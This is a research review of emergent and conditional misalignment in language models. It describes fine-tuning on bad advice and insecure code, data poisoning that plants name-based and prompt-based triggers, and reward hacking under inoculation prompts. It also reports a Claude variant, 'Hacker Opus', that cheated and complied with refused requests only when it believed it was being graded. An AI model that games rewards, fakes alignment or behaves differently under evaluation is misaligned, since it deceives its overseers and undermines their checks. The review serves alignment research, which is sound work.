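Wang and colleagues looked for such a shared quantity inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, into many features. They trained it on activations from pretraining text, then compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad examples. Of 2.1 million features, they examined the 1,000 that had become most active on the test questions. They strengthened each one in the original model and weakened it in the misaligned models.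 Ten features had a strong effect in both directions.

The strongest of the ten features was most active on pretraining passages in which morally questionable characters speak, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the others were most active on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the 6,000 training examples were bad, even though the same models showed no misaligned behavior on the test questions. As the calculation above suggests, a shared quantity can change a lot before any answers change.

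Reinforcement learning also produced the effect. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and the model became misaligned on many subjects. In the experiments with training examples, another model had been told to write the bad answers, so fine-tuning might have copied that model's character along with its words. A reward is a single number, so it contains nothing to copy. The researchers take this as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. In its written reasoning, the trained model sometimes referred to itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

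However, features that grow during fine-tuning could also be a result of misalignment rather than a route to it. Nadaf therefore extracted a candidate direction before any fine-tuning. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write an answer, then ran the identical text through the model twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Because the text was the same, the difference in activations reflected only the description. For each of four subjects, including code, Nadaf kept the subspace formed by the four main directions of this difference, out of 5,120 dimensions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, while random ones would overlap by less than 0.001.

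Nadaf then removed the shared subspace or added it, always with a random subspace or vector for comparison, except in the experiment on gradients.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0%, down from 27.7% | 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Remove it from the activations only after fine-tuning | Reduced by about a third | No reduction with a random subspace |
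| Add it to a model without fine-tuning | Up to 45.4%, from 0.0% | No misalignment with a random vector |
| Remove it from the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% without the removal |

The fall to 0.0% is less informative than it looks because, with the subspace removed, the model didn't learn to give the narrow bad advice either and so had nothing to generalize. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention might have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. Adding the direction avoids this problem. It raised the rate of misaligned answers in steps from 0.3% to 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% in a model that had never been trained on a bad example, and nearly all the answers remained coherent. This is good evidence that the direction exists before the narrow training and can produce broad misalignment, at least in this model.

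The first and last rows of the table need not conflict, because the two interventions block different things. Even if the weights can't write directly into the subspace, changes elsewhere in the network can strengthen the same activations indirectly. Nadaf also trained far fewer weights in the gradient experiment, so he compares each intervention only with its own control.

Nadaf's measurements of the first gradient step provide weaker support. He compared how much one step on insecure code, and one on the same code in an educational frame, raised the probability of misaligned answers relative to acceptable ones. The insecure version raised it more, but the difference was only about 7% of their shared effect, and a step on ordinary chat data raised it more than either, so most of the initial effect was not specific to bad intent. After full training, a judge model rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers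 as misaligned for the models trained on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. Betley and colleagues' educational control gave clearly different results from insecure code in GPT-4o, but not in Nadaf's models.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that data demonstrating a character have a stronger effect than data that merely contain errors. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary questions answered in an evil character, and both became misaligned on other subjects. Fine-tuning on wrong advice about the same subjects caused almost no misalignment. It did lower the models' scores on a general knowledge test, while fine-tuning on the evil character barely changed them. This fits the explanation in terms of authors, because a wrong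 answer may come from an incompetent author as easily as from a malicious one.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Domingues and colleagues list three competing types of explanation, based on a latent persona, the intent implied by the data, and properties of the training process. They note that nobody has tested these against one another under the same conditions. Fine-tuning may also erode earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues used the model's activations on a set of questions before fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in which ones would get bad answers afterward. That supports the idea that the existing model affects how the behavior spreads, but it doesn't favor a persona over any other existing structure.

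### How robust the effect is

Emergent misalignment does not appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but among their 12 open models only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both of two runs with different random seeds. Three more showed it in one run. Larger models were more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67), and the two that showed it in both runs had more than 200 billion parameters. Size is not the only factor, since Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time after training on bad advice. Wang and colleagues also found that bad advice had a stronger effect than insecure code. The 12 open models may have been harder to change mainly because they were trained on insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated their tests with medical data, the correlation with size rose to 0.90.

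The measured rates are also uncertain. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues tested them in another 2026 paper whose title begins with *Position*, about the evidence for human-like forms of misalignment. When they scored the same answers with different judge models and slightly different rules for borderline scores, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Differences of a few percentage points between studies may therefore reflect the judge and not the model. The 6% figure from the original 48 questions is within this range, though it comes from a different model.

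Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on two kinds of harmless data. The model gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on scatological answers. They treat these rates as a baseline for emergent misalignment, because unusual data seem to erode safety training even without any harmful intent. This is a serious objection to studies that report a rate of 5% from malicious data and attribute it to malice. The results still support the claim that narrow data can change a model broadly, and they suggest that the data need not be malicious to do so.

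Fine-tuning on ordinary good answers seems much safer than fine-tuning on odd ones. Domingues and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the *Position* paper, tested eight open models on 13 data sets known to cause emergent misalignment. They used 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of misbehavior, leaving out any on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the data sets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misbehavior, so neither the test questions nor the act of fine-tuning explains the effect. Models with the same overall rate of misbehavior misbehaved in quite different ways, which doesn't fit well with a single "evil" direction that fine-tuning turns up or down. Wang and colleagues had also seen such differences and linked them to different combinations of features. Domingues and colleagues trained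 each model only once per data set, which is a weakness given how much results varied between runs in other studies.

Real data give less clear-cut results than these controls. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but the most upvoted ones also caused some.

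The speed of recovery has also attracted criticism. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model, misaligned by insecure code, on secure code. The misaligned answers almost disappeared after 35 gradient steps with four examples each. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

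The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice did make the model misaligned again. Their summary says that rapid realignment largely disappears once lengths match, but the clearest result in the body of the paper is that the model loses its apparent immunity to renewed misalignment. The length-matched data still realigned the model soon after the switch. Nadaf reads the result the same way. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that a few good examples protect a model permanently, but weaker reason to doubt that they help at first. It is unknown whether length differences also affected OpenAI's recovery experiment.

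Rao and colleagues also failed to confirm an earlier report that the direction of weight updates changes suddenly just as misalignment appears. In their runs the direction fluctuated throughout, whether the model was improving or deteriorating. This undermines the idea of a sharp internal transition but hardly affects the evidence from adding and removing directions, because those experiments intervened on the model and measured the resulting behavior. The broad effect has held up against matched controls in some models with some data, but its universality and the precision of its published rates have not.

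### Small pushes along existing directions

For rare training signals, the important quantity in the calculation above is *b*, how strongly a direction the model already has affects the behavior being trained. The effect of a given amount of training on other subjects grows with the square of *b*. A few examples can therefore change a great deal if *b* is large, because the model doesn't have to learn a new way of behaving on each subject, but they mostly teach a habit specific to the subject they cover if *b* is small. Researchers can't tell which case applies by counting the examples, and apparently can't tell by reading them either, since they predicted side effects poorly from the data.

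A change to a shared direction is also easier to reverse, because training on any subject that uses the direction can restore it. For example, training on correct health advice realigned a model that training on insecure code had misaligned. In the toy model of reward conflicts, such a direction would have both a large gradient *g* and a large pull *k*, so a rare signal could move it quickly but have little lasting effect. The exception would be a direction that ordinary training does not pull on, as Carlsmith's argument suggests for goals about the distant future.

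However, these experiments are not good evidence about very small shares of unusual examples, because in most of them such examples made up all or a large part of the fine-tuning data. The smallest share with a measurable effect inside the model was 5%, and at that share the model's answers hadn't changed.

None of them examined the goal horizon either. A shared direction for how far ahead a speaker looks is plausible, because pretraining text includes writers who plan for decades and writers who care only about the task at hand. To test for one with Nadaf's method, researchers could run the same text through a model after describing the speaker as concerned only with the present task, then as concerned with results years later, and check whether the difference in activations is similar for code, medicine and business. They would still have to find out whether reward conflicts push the model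 along that direction. A penalty for writing notes to a later run might instead push the model along a narrower direction, such as a tendency to finish the assigned work before doing anything else.

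## When diluted examples are learned as a conditional rule

What a model learns from a few unusual examples depends partly on the other examples in the run. In some recent experiments, the unusual examples had almost no effect until researchers added ordinary ones, and the model then learned the unusual behavior as a rule for particular circumstances. This is surprising because ordinary examples would seem likely to weaken an unusual signal or, as with the 250 poisoned documents, make little difference.

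### German answers from lists of numbers

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) builds on subliminal learning, in which a model fine-tuned on text written by another copy of itself can acquire a trait of that copy, even if the text is unrelated to the trait. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were plain lists of integers, so no training example contained a German word. To make the clean data, they removed the German instruction and had the same model continue similar lists for users with other names or no name.

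They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of the Michael lists for ten passes and gave it everyday prompts, such as a request for a short story. It never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. When they added 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and 0% of the time when the prompt mentioned another name or none. In a similar experiment, the rate for Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller Google model, went from 0% to 98.7%.

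The longer training that comes with added data doesn't explain the result. Training on the 5,000 Michael lists alone for as many gradient steps as the largest mixture still gave 0%, and training on 100,000 Michael lists alone gave at most 4.0%. The examples didn't need to be repeated. Models trained on 50,000 different Michael lists once each, among a million clean ones, answered Michael in German 84.0% of the time.

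In another experiment, the researchers kept the data set at 30,000 lists and varied the share written for Michael. The rate of German answers was 0% when no lists were written for him, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were, and fell back to 0% when all were. In a second, independent set of runs, the rate at 30% was only 36.7% and the peak came at 35%. The rise and fall is therefore a more reliable finding than the height or exact position of the peak.

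### Bird names, reward hacks and digits

Subliminal learning is unusual, so Clarke and colleagues looked for the same pattern in data where the responses carry the signal. One experiment used the archaic bird names that had given GPT-4.1 a 19th-century persona. They put the name Michael before each request for a bird and trained Qwen3-8B on 600 of these examples. The model showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When they added 20,000 examples to the training data in which users called James or Alice received current bird names, the figure rose to 71.9%, while answers to the other names rarely showed the persona.

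The model that judged these answers was lenient. The main human rater checked 220 answers from related Gemma runs that the model had counted as 19th-century, and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. Many of the others contained just an archaic phrase or two. These fragments also appeared only in answers to Michael, so the check casts doubt on the size of the effect more than on its dependence on the name.

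A third experiment involved reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. In one training example, the user asks for a definition of "genetic algorithm" and says the score will be the proportion of technical keywords, and the assistant replies with a string of keywords. Each reward-hacking example came with an inoculation prompt, which is a system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) that asks for the bad behavior during training. Developers hope the model will then link the behavior to the request and behave well when the request is absent. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks, with a system prompt describing a helpful assistant.

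Every training set had 970 examples, so every run had the same number of gradient steps. When all 970 were reward hacks, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 194, a fifth of the examples, were reward hacks, the rate was higher, at 15.7%. That model's rate under the ordinary assistant prompt was 4.5%, close to the untrained model's. The researchers reported each run at its worst point in training, which raises these figures slightly. Using fewer reward hacks had a much smaller effect here than using fewer bad examples had in the German experiment.

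Clarke and colleagues also found the pattern in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They put a white patch in the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them 7. The network then classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7, although no training image showed those digits with the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. Even without these clean images, the network learned to classify patched images of 0 to 4 as 7, but it also classified 83.5% of unpatched images of those digits as 7. For 0 to 4, the clean images mainly limited the wrong label to patched images.

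### A regression with two features

The proposed explanation is that clean lists let the model attribute the German source to the name Michael rather than to the number task. Every Michael list involves both, so the model can't tell from those lists alone which one goes with the German source. Clean lists have the task without the name and come from a model that wasn't told to use German, so only the name can account for the difference.

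Clarke and colleagues express this as a ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits data while penalizing large coefficients. In simplified notation, let the trait have strength 1 in each poisoned example and 0 in each clean one. Let *t* be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task and *m* the part it attributes to Michael. With *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*꜀ clean examples, training minimizes

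*n*ₚ(1 − *t* − *m*)² + *n*꜀*t*² + *at*² + *cm*²

The first term measures the error on poisoned examples, and the second measures the error on clean examples, which contain the task but not the trait. The last two penalize changes from the original model. The constant *a* is much smaller than *c* because the task takes up most of the text and the name is one word. The model can produce the same output with a smaller change in its response to a large feature than to a small one. For illustration, the researchers use *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500.

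At the minimum, *cm* = (*a* + *n*꜀)*t*. Without clean examples, *m* is therefore one-thirtieth of *t*. With 5,000 poisoned examples, the model attributes about 96% of the trait to the task and 3% to Michael. An everyday question doesn't involve number lists, so only the 3% can affect the answer, and the trait stays invisible. With 100,000 clean examples, attributing the trait to the task would cause errors on all of them, so *t* falls to about 1% and *m* rises to 76%. The general solution is

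*m* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *n*꜀))

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Part of the trait attributed to Michael |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% |
| 400 | 100,000 | 21% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 6% |

The researchers assume that the rate of German answers rises with these percentages, but the percentages aren't themselves that rate. Once clean examples are plentiful, adding more has little effect and *m* approaches 1/(1 + *c*/*n*ₚ), which depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share. To allow for clean data that only partly resemble the poisoned examples, the researchers multiply *n*꜀ by a similarity between 0 and 1. At zero similarity, clean data have no effect on *m*.

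Activation measurements in two of the fine-tuned models support this account. The researchers first determined the direction in which the German instruction shifts Qwen3-8B's activations. In a model trained only on 100,000 Michael lists, the activations had moved slightly in that direction for every name (100 units for Michael and 51 for others), but the model didn't answer in German. In a model trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones, the activations had moved 600 units in that direction for Michael and hardly at all for other names.

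The regression doesn't fit every result. For a data set of fixed size, it predicts the strongest effect when half of the examples are poisoned, provided the clean examples are otherwise just like them. The German experiment should come close to meeting that condition, but its effects peaked at 30% and 35% poisoned. The regression also predicts that no number of poisoned examples works without clean ones, but Gemma learned to answer Michael in German from Michael lists alone, at a rate of up to 26% on average with 50,000 lists and 100% with 200,000.

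### How few marked examples are enough

Clean data did not make up for too few poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned nothing from 400 Michael lists. With 500 Michael lists, it answered Michael in German 18.0% of the time at the end of training, and with 1,500, 70.0% of the time. Increasing the number to 5,000 added only two percentage points.

Too much clean data could also weaken the effect. With 500 Michael lists, two runs peaked at rates of 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but at 0% and 2% with 200,000. The decline began roughly where batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. This resembles the toy model's columns with a strong pull, in which a change fades before the next push arrives. With 1,500 Michael lists, however, the highest rates stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean lists, when batches averaged about half a poisoned example.

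About 0.4% of that last mixture was poisoned, far more than the one in 100,000 rate of a very rare reward conflict. But the gibberish backdoor worked when most batches contained no poisoned document. The signal in a list of numbers is probably much fainter than several hundred random tokens, so these minimums apply more to faint signals than to rare signals in general.

The training algorithm also mattered. These experiments used the usual kind, which rescales each update. When Clarke and colleagues used plain gradient steps instead, Gemma never answered in German. In the bird experiment, plain steps transmitted some of the persona, but about equally for Michael (8.8%) and for other prompts (10.1%), so the model didn't learn the condition. The researchers note that these models may have been trained too little.

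### Conditional misalignment

Mixing benign data into training data that alone would make a model misbehave can hide the misbehavior instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for misaligned behavior that appears only on prompts resembling the training context.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions for emergent misalignment. When the researchers changed the road trip in "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. On a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. These rates are low, but neither question is about recipes.

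The effect was larger when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The researchers then added a system prompt requiring every answer to be a Python string. With this prompt, the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one trained on 90%, so the share of insecure code made little difference to behavior in a coding context. The share had some effect on individual questions, but on some of them a larger share led to fewer misaligned answers.

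Dubiński and colleagues suggest that, as in ordinary emergent misalignment, the bad examples cause both a general change in behavior and a tendency tied to their context. Training on benign data penalizes the general change, because it causes errors on those data, but has little effect on the contextual tendency. The benign examples therefore have the same role as the clean lists in the regression, although the bad examples here were effective to begin with.

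Benign data reduced misalignment more when it came after the bad examples than when it was mixed with them. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Under the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt but far below the 22.3% of the model trained on a mixture. Timing seems to matter here, as it did for the Llama backdoors that faded when 100,000 clean examples followed the poisoned ones. In a mixture, the bad examples keep reinforcing the tendency to misbehave in a particular context until training ends.

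A model may not need any benign examples to learn such a condition. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) fine-tuned three open models only on harmful medical advice. Every training prompt ended with an instruction to put the answer between two tags. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time when the test prompts included this instruction, and 0.0% to 1.0% of the time when they didn't. Adding benign medical examples to the training data made little difference.

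The regression offers one way to reconcile this with the German experiment. An instruction about the form of the whole answer is a larger feature than a name, so the constant *c* should be smaller. If *c* were as small as *a*, the formula would put *m* at about one half even without clean data. But training details also matter. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice with an inoculation prompt and no clean data. At a low learning rate, much of the misalignment was confined to the prompt, with the model misaligned 53.4% of the time when the prompt was present and 11.3% when it was absent. At a higher learning rate, the prompt did not confine the misalignment. With 30,000 clean examples, the misalignment stayed confined even at the higher rate. Contrasting data thus seem to make the confinement more reliable without always being necessary.

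### Inoculation prompts as triggers

Inoculation prompts are an attempt to use this effect for safety. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that in a 2025 Anthropic study, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to consider harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the study found that inoculation prompts reduced this emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a realistic reinforcement learning setting, and Anthropic began using them to train Claude.

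However, if a model links bad behavior to a request, the request can become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him. Each of the 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. GPT-4.1 models trained on this mixture identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time when prompted in the same format.

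The researchers then repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models seldom or never claimed to be Hitler when tested without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with the training prompt. In some models, prompts that shared only some words with it also triggered the claim, including one that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters. A differently worded inoculation prompt produced a much narrower trigger, so it was hard to predict which prompts would trigger the claim.

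The same problem affects the educational version of the insecure code, which had seemed to prevent most of the broad misalignment. GPT-4.1 models trained on it almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the researchers wrapped the questions in text about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect.

Making the training more like reinforcement learning weakened the triggers, though Dubiński and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning itself. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. The prompt later made it misaligned 21.6% of the time when another model had written the wrong answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a similar experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned under the prompt 18.4% of the time when the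 training data had no written reasoning, and 3.1% when it did.

Changing a model's beliefs about reward hacking may not substitute for a prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning on coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and the documents did not prevent the emergent misalignment that followed.

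### Tasks that look graded

In all these experiments, researchers chose the feature that separated the bad examples from the rest. Ordinary reinforcement learning may already contain such a feature, because its tasks tend to look as if a program will grade them. An August 2026 Anthropic study by Richard Qi and colleagues suggests that this can confine what a model learns there to tasks that look the same way. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they trained a version of Claude, which they named Hacker Opus, on the worst environments they could find, where tasks were often faulty or impossible and cheating was rewarded.

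Hacker Opus cheated readily on benchmark tasks. On safety tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the regular model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that a request would be graded and placed a visible grader in its environment, it complied with requests that it otherwise refused. This is close to conditional misalignment and the opposite of emergent misalignment on the standard questions. The result is surprising because, as the blog points out, skills learned on such tasks do carry over to ordinary use.

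This is a secondhand account of one model, and it doesn't give rates. The faulty environments weren't rare in that training, and the ordinary behavior that survived came from earlier stages, not from benign examples mixed in at a known share. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can keep separate habits for graded and ungraded situations, but weak evidence about how much ordinary data this takes.

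Other findings make it plausible that models notice whether a task is graded. OpenAI reports that o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about how a task was rewarded, graded or overseen during some capabilities-focused reinforcement learning. It saw this in safety tests, capability tests and games. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that training on reward hacking made two open models' behavior depend more on what they believed a grader would reward, though the effect was much larger in one.

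*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a more direct intervention on Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations that distinguished prompts about automatic grading from prompts about human evaluation. Pushing the activations along this direction changed the model's behavior on tests of violence, falsehoods and reward hacking. The researchers say they are unsure how to interpret the result. A direction built from contrasting prompts may also capture other differences between them, such as how formal or technical the setting seems.

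Nobody has settled why Hacker Opus misbehaved only on graded tasks. The blog suggests that the model had an innocent explanation for cheating, that it was completing its training, much as the classroom framing explained the insecure code. But the classroom framing left GPT-4.1 misaligned on classroom-like prompts, so an innocent explanation may limit where a model misbehaves without preventing the misbehavior.

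The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist proposed in *models may behave differently in graded episodes* that reflexes, such as a clickbait writing style, carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use, but multi-step pursuit of a goal does not. In a related exchange, Nostalgebraist described the conflict as between a model's persona and a collection of habits that had been useful in training, with no general drive for reward. Another participant replied that growing evidence across models contradicts this view. If a general drive for reward does develop, multi-step pursuit of a goal could also carry over whenever a model regards an ordinary situation as graded.

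### When the rule does not stay confined

Plentiful ordinary examples can thus limit the effect of a rare signal to the circumstances in which it occurs. A reward conflict, for instance, might change what a model does in similar conflicts and little else. This works only if some feature separates the rare cases from the ordinary ones. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the lists in nine versions of the German experiment, the rate of German answers fell to 0% in every version. Without the names, the model had no condition to learn, and the clean lists contradicted the rest.

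A behavior can also spread to every case when the model has no usable feature to tell the cases apart. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) includes a number-sorting task in which a model could cheat on some prompts but not on others. In the standard version, the prompts where cheating was impossible contained an explicit instruction about the form of the answer. In a harder version, the two kinds of prompt differed only in whether the largest number came first in the list. The model didn't pick up on this difference, so it tried to cheat on every prompt and never learned to sort. Cheating was rewarded often enough to become a general habit, whereas in the German experiment the clean lists outweighed the signal.

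The ordinary examples also have to resemble the rare ones. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, Qwen3-8B no longer answered Michael in German, even though the name still marked the poisoned lists. Replacing half of them only weakened the effect, and how much depended on who had written the replacement answers. In the reward-hacking experiment, misalignment was 6.0% when the ordinary examples were mathematics problems, 9.7% when they were general instructions, and 15.7% when they were ordinary answers to similar tasks. Training data for a real model cover so many tasks that some ordinary examples will probably resemble almost any rare one.

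A feature can appear in every training prompt and still fail to confine the learned behavior to prompts that contain it. Saxena's models trained on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers 6.25% to 16.25% of the time even without the instruction that had marked every training prompt. Those trained on extreme sports recommendations did so 2.5% of the time or less. Saxena attributes the difference to how much each subject overlaps with general knowledge, since ideas about risk and investment come up in many other contexts.

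## Unintended rewards in a small share of reinforcement learning

Most experiments described so far trained models on finished text, which shows a model exactly what to produce. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, so a rare reward signal has an effect only if those attempts differ in the behavior the signal rewards or penalizes.

### Selection among attempts

If a behavior appears in each attempt independently with probability *p*, the chance that a group of 16, the size DeepSeek used, includes attempts both with and without it is

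1 − *p*^16 − (1 − *p*)^16

The chance of a mixed group is 81% for a behavior that appears in 10% of attempts, 15% for one that appears in 1%, and 1.6% for one that appears in 0.1%. The formula is symmetrical, so the chance is also only 1.6% when a penalty targets something the model does in 99.9% of its attempts.

A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, applies similar reasoning to the cognitive patterns behind behavior. According to its behavioral selection model, training favors a pattern to the extent that the pattern leads to behavior that causes the pattern to be selected. Patterns that were more probable to begin with also have an advantage. The post uses "motivation" broadly enough to include the idea that an opening bracket in code should have a closing one. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* adds that exploration determines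 which motivations the reward evaluates. The reward cannot directly affect a motivation that makes no difference to any attempt, much as Carlsmith argued about long-term goals that never reduce reward.

### Measuring the selection of a trait

Researchers have begun to measure these pressures. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that describes which training pressures make some of a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, wrote the paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and reports that the framework held up across different training pipelines and models. The framework's developers want measurements that provide a common basis for comparing the mostly qualitative arguments about how training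 changes a model. If they can identify the pressure that makes a misaligned trait more common, they can address the cause directly.

A separate paper from the University of Cambridge gives the arithmetic of selection in a simple form. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give each attempt a score *s* for some trait, such as agreeing with the user. The average score over all attempts is the trait level *T*. An update multiplies the probability of each attempt by some factor *ω*, which averages 1 over the attempts. The trait level then changes by

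Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω*·Δ*s*]

where Cov is the covariance and E the average over attempts before the update. The covariance, which they call the selection term, is positive if the update favors attempts with high scores. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the score of the same attempt. It is zero for a trait that anyone can read off the text, because the text stays the same. For an internal trait, such as the strength of a particular activation, it may not be zero, because the model that processes the text has changed. This is the Price equation, which George Price developed in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next.

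In an invented example, a model writes a plan in 20% of its attempts. Attempts with a plan succeed 60% of the time and the others 50% of the time. An update raises the probability of every successful attempt by 4.8% and lowers that of every failed one by 5.2%. On average, this multiplies the probability of attempts with a plan by 1.008 and that of attempts without one by 0.998. For a trait that is present in a share *p* of attempts and absent from the rest, the covariance between the trait and the multiplier is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between these averages, or 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0016. Planning therefore rises from 20% to 20.16% of attempts, although the reward depends only on success.

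If the model had planned in only 0.1% of its attempts, the same factors would have raised that share by 0.001 percentage points, 160 times less. If it had always planned or never planned, the share would not have changed. In practice, a rare behavior probably gains even less, because an update's effect on planning comes mainly from attempts that contain a plan, and most batches would have few.

Soubki and colleagues call a trait that changes in this way a hitchhiker. They compare it to the male widowbird's long tail, which attracts mates but apparently doesn't help the bird hold its territory. Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four answer options and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included another person's suggestion, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. They then measured how much more often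 the model chose a wrong answer when the prompt suggested that answer than when it suggested a different wrong one.

Training lasted 100 updates of 128 answers each. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. Models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions, followed none of the wrong ones. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess, so following it doesn't increase the expected reward. The reward was the same in every run, and whether the model learned to agree depended on how agreement correlated with success.

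In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues followed 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model over 20 updates on school mathematics. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, while accuracy continued to rise afterward. The changes given by the Price equation had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. A close match is expected, because the equation follows from the definitions of its terms and can fail only through measurement error. It attributes a change between two checkpoints to selection or transmission, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't predict the rest of a run.

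The distinction between the two terms matters for goals. Writing notes for a later run is a trait of the text, so only selection can make it rarer. The goal behind the notes is internal to the model, so training could in principle change the goal without changing which notes the model writes, or stop the notes without changing the goal.

### Counting successful groups

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how often a rare behavior must succeed during reinforcement learning before a model adopts it. They trained models of about 10.7 million parameters from scratch on 9 million text games in which a player has to get past obstacles such as a locked chest. The usual tool, a key, works 80% of the time on a normal lock. In a small share of games the lock has changed, so the key never works but a hammer does. A failed key could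 therefore mean a changed lock or bad luck. If 5% of locks have changed, an ideal player puts the chance of a changed lock at 21% after one failure and 57% after two, and should switch to the hammer once that chance passes about 44%.

Scripted players generated the games in the training data, so the researchers could control how often the data showed a timely switch. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning for 102,400 attempts, rewarding them for getting out within a step limit. The models whose data had often shown the switch became more decisive. For a lock that changes 5% of the time, the probability they assigned to the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure, when switching is premature, and rose from 56% to 77% after two.

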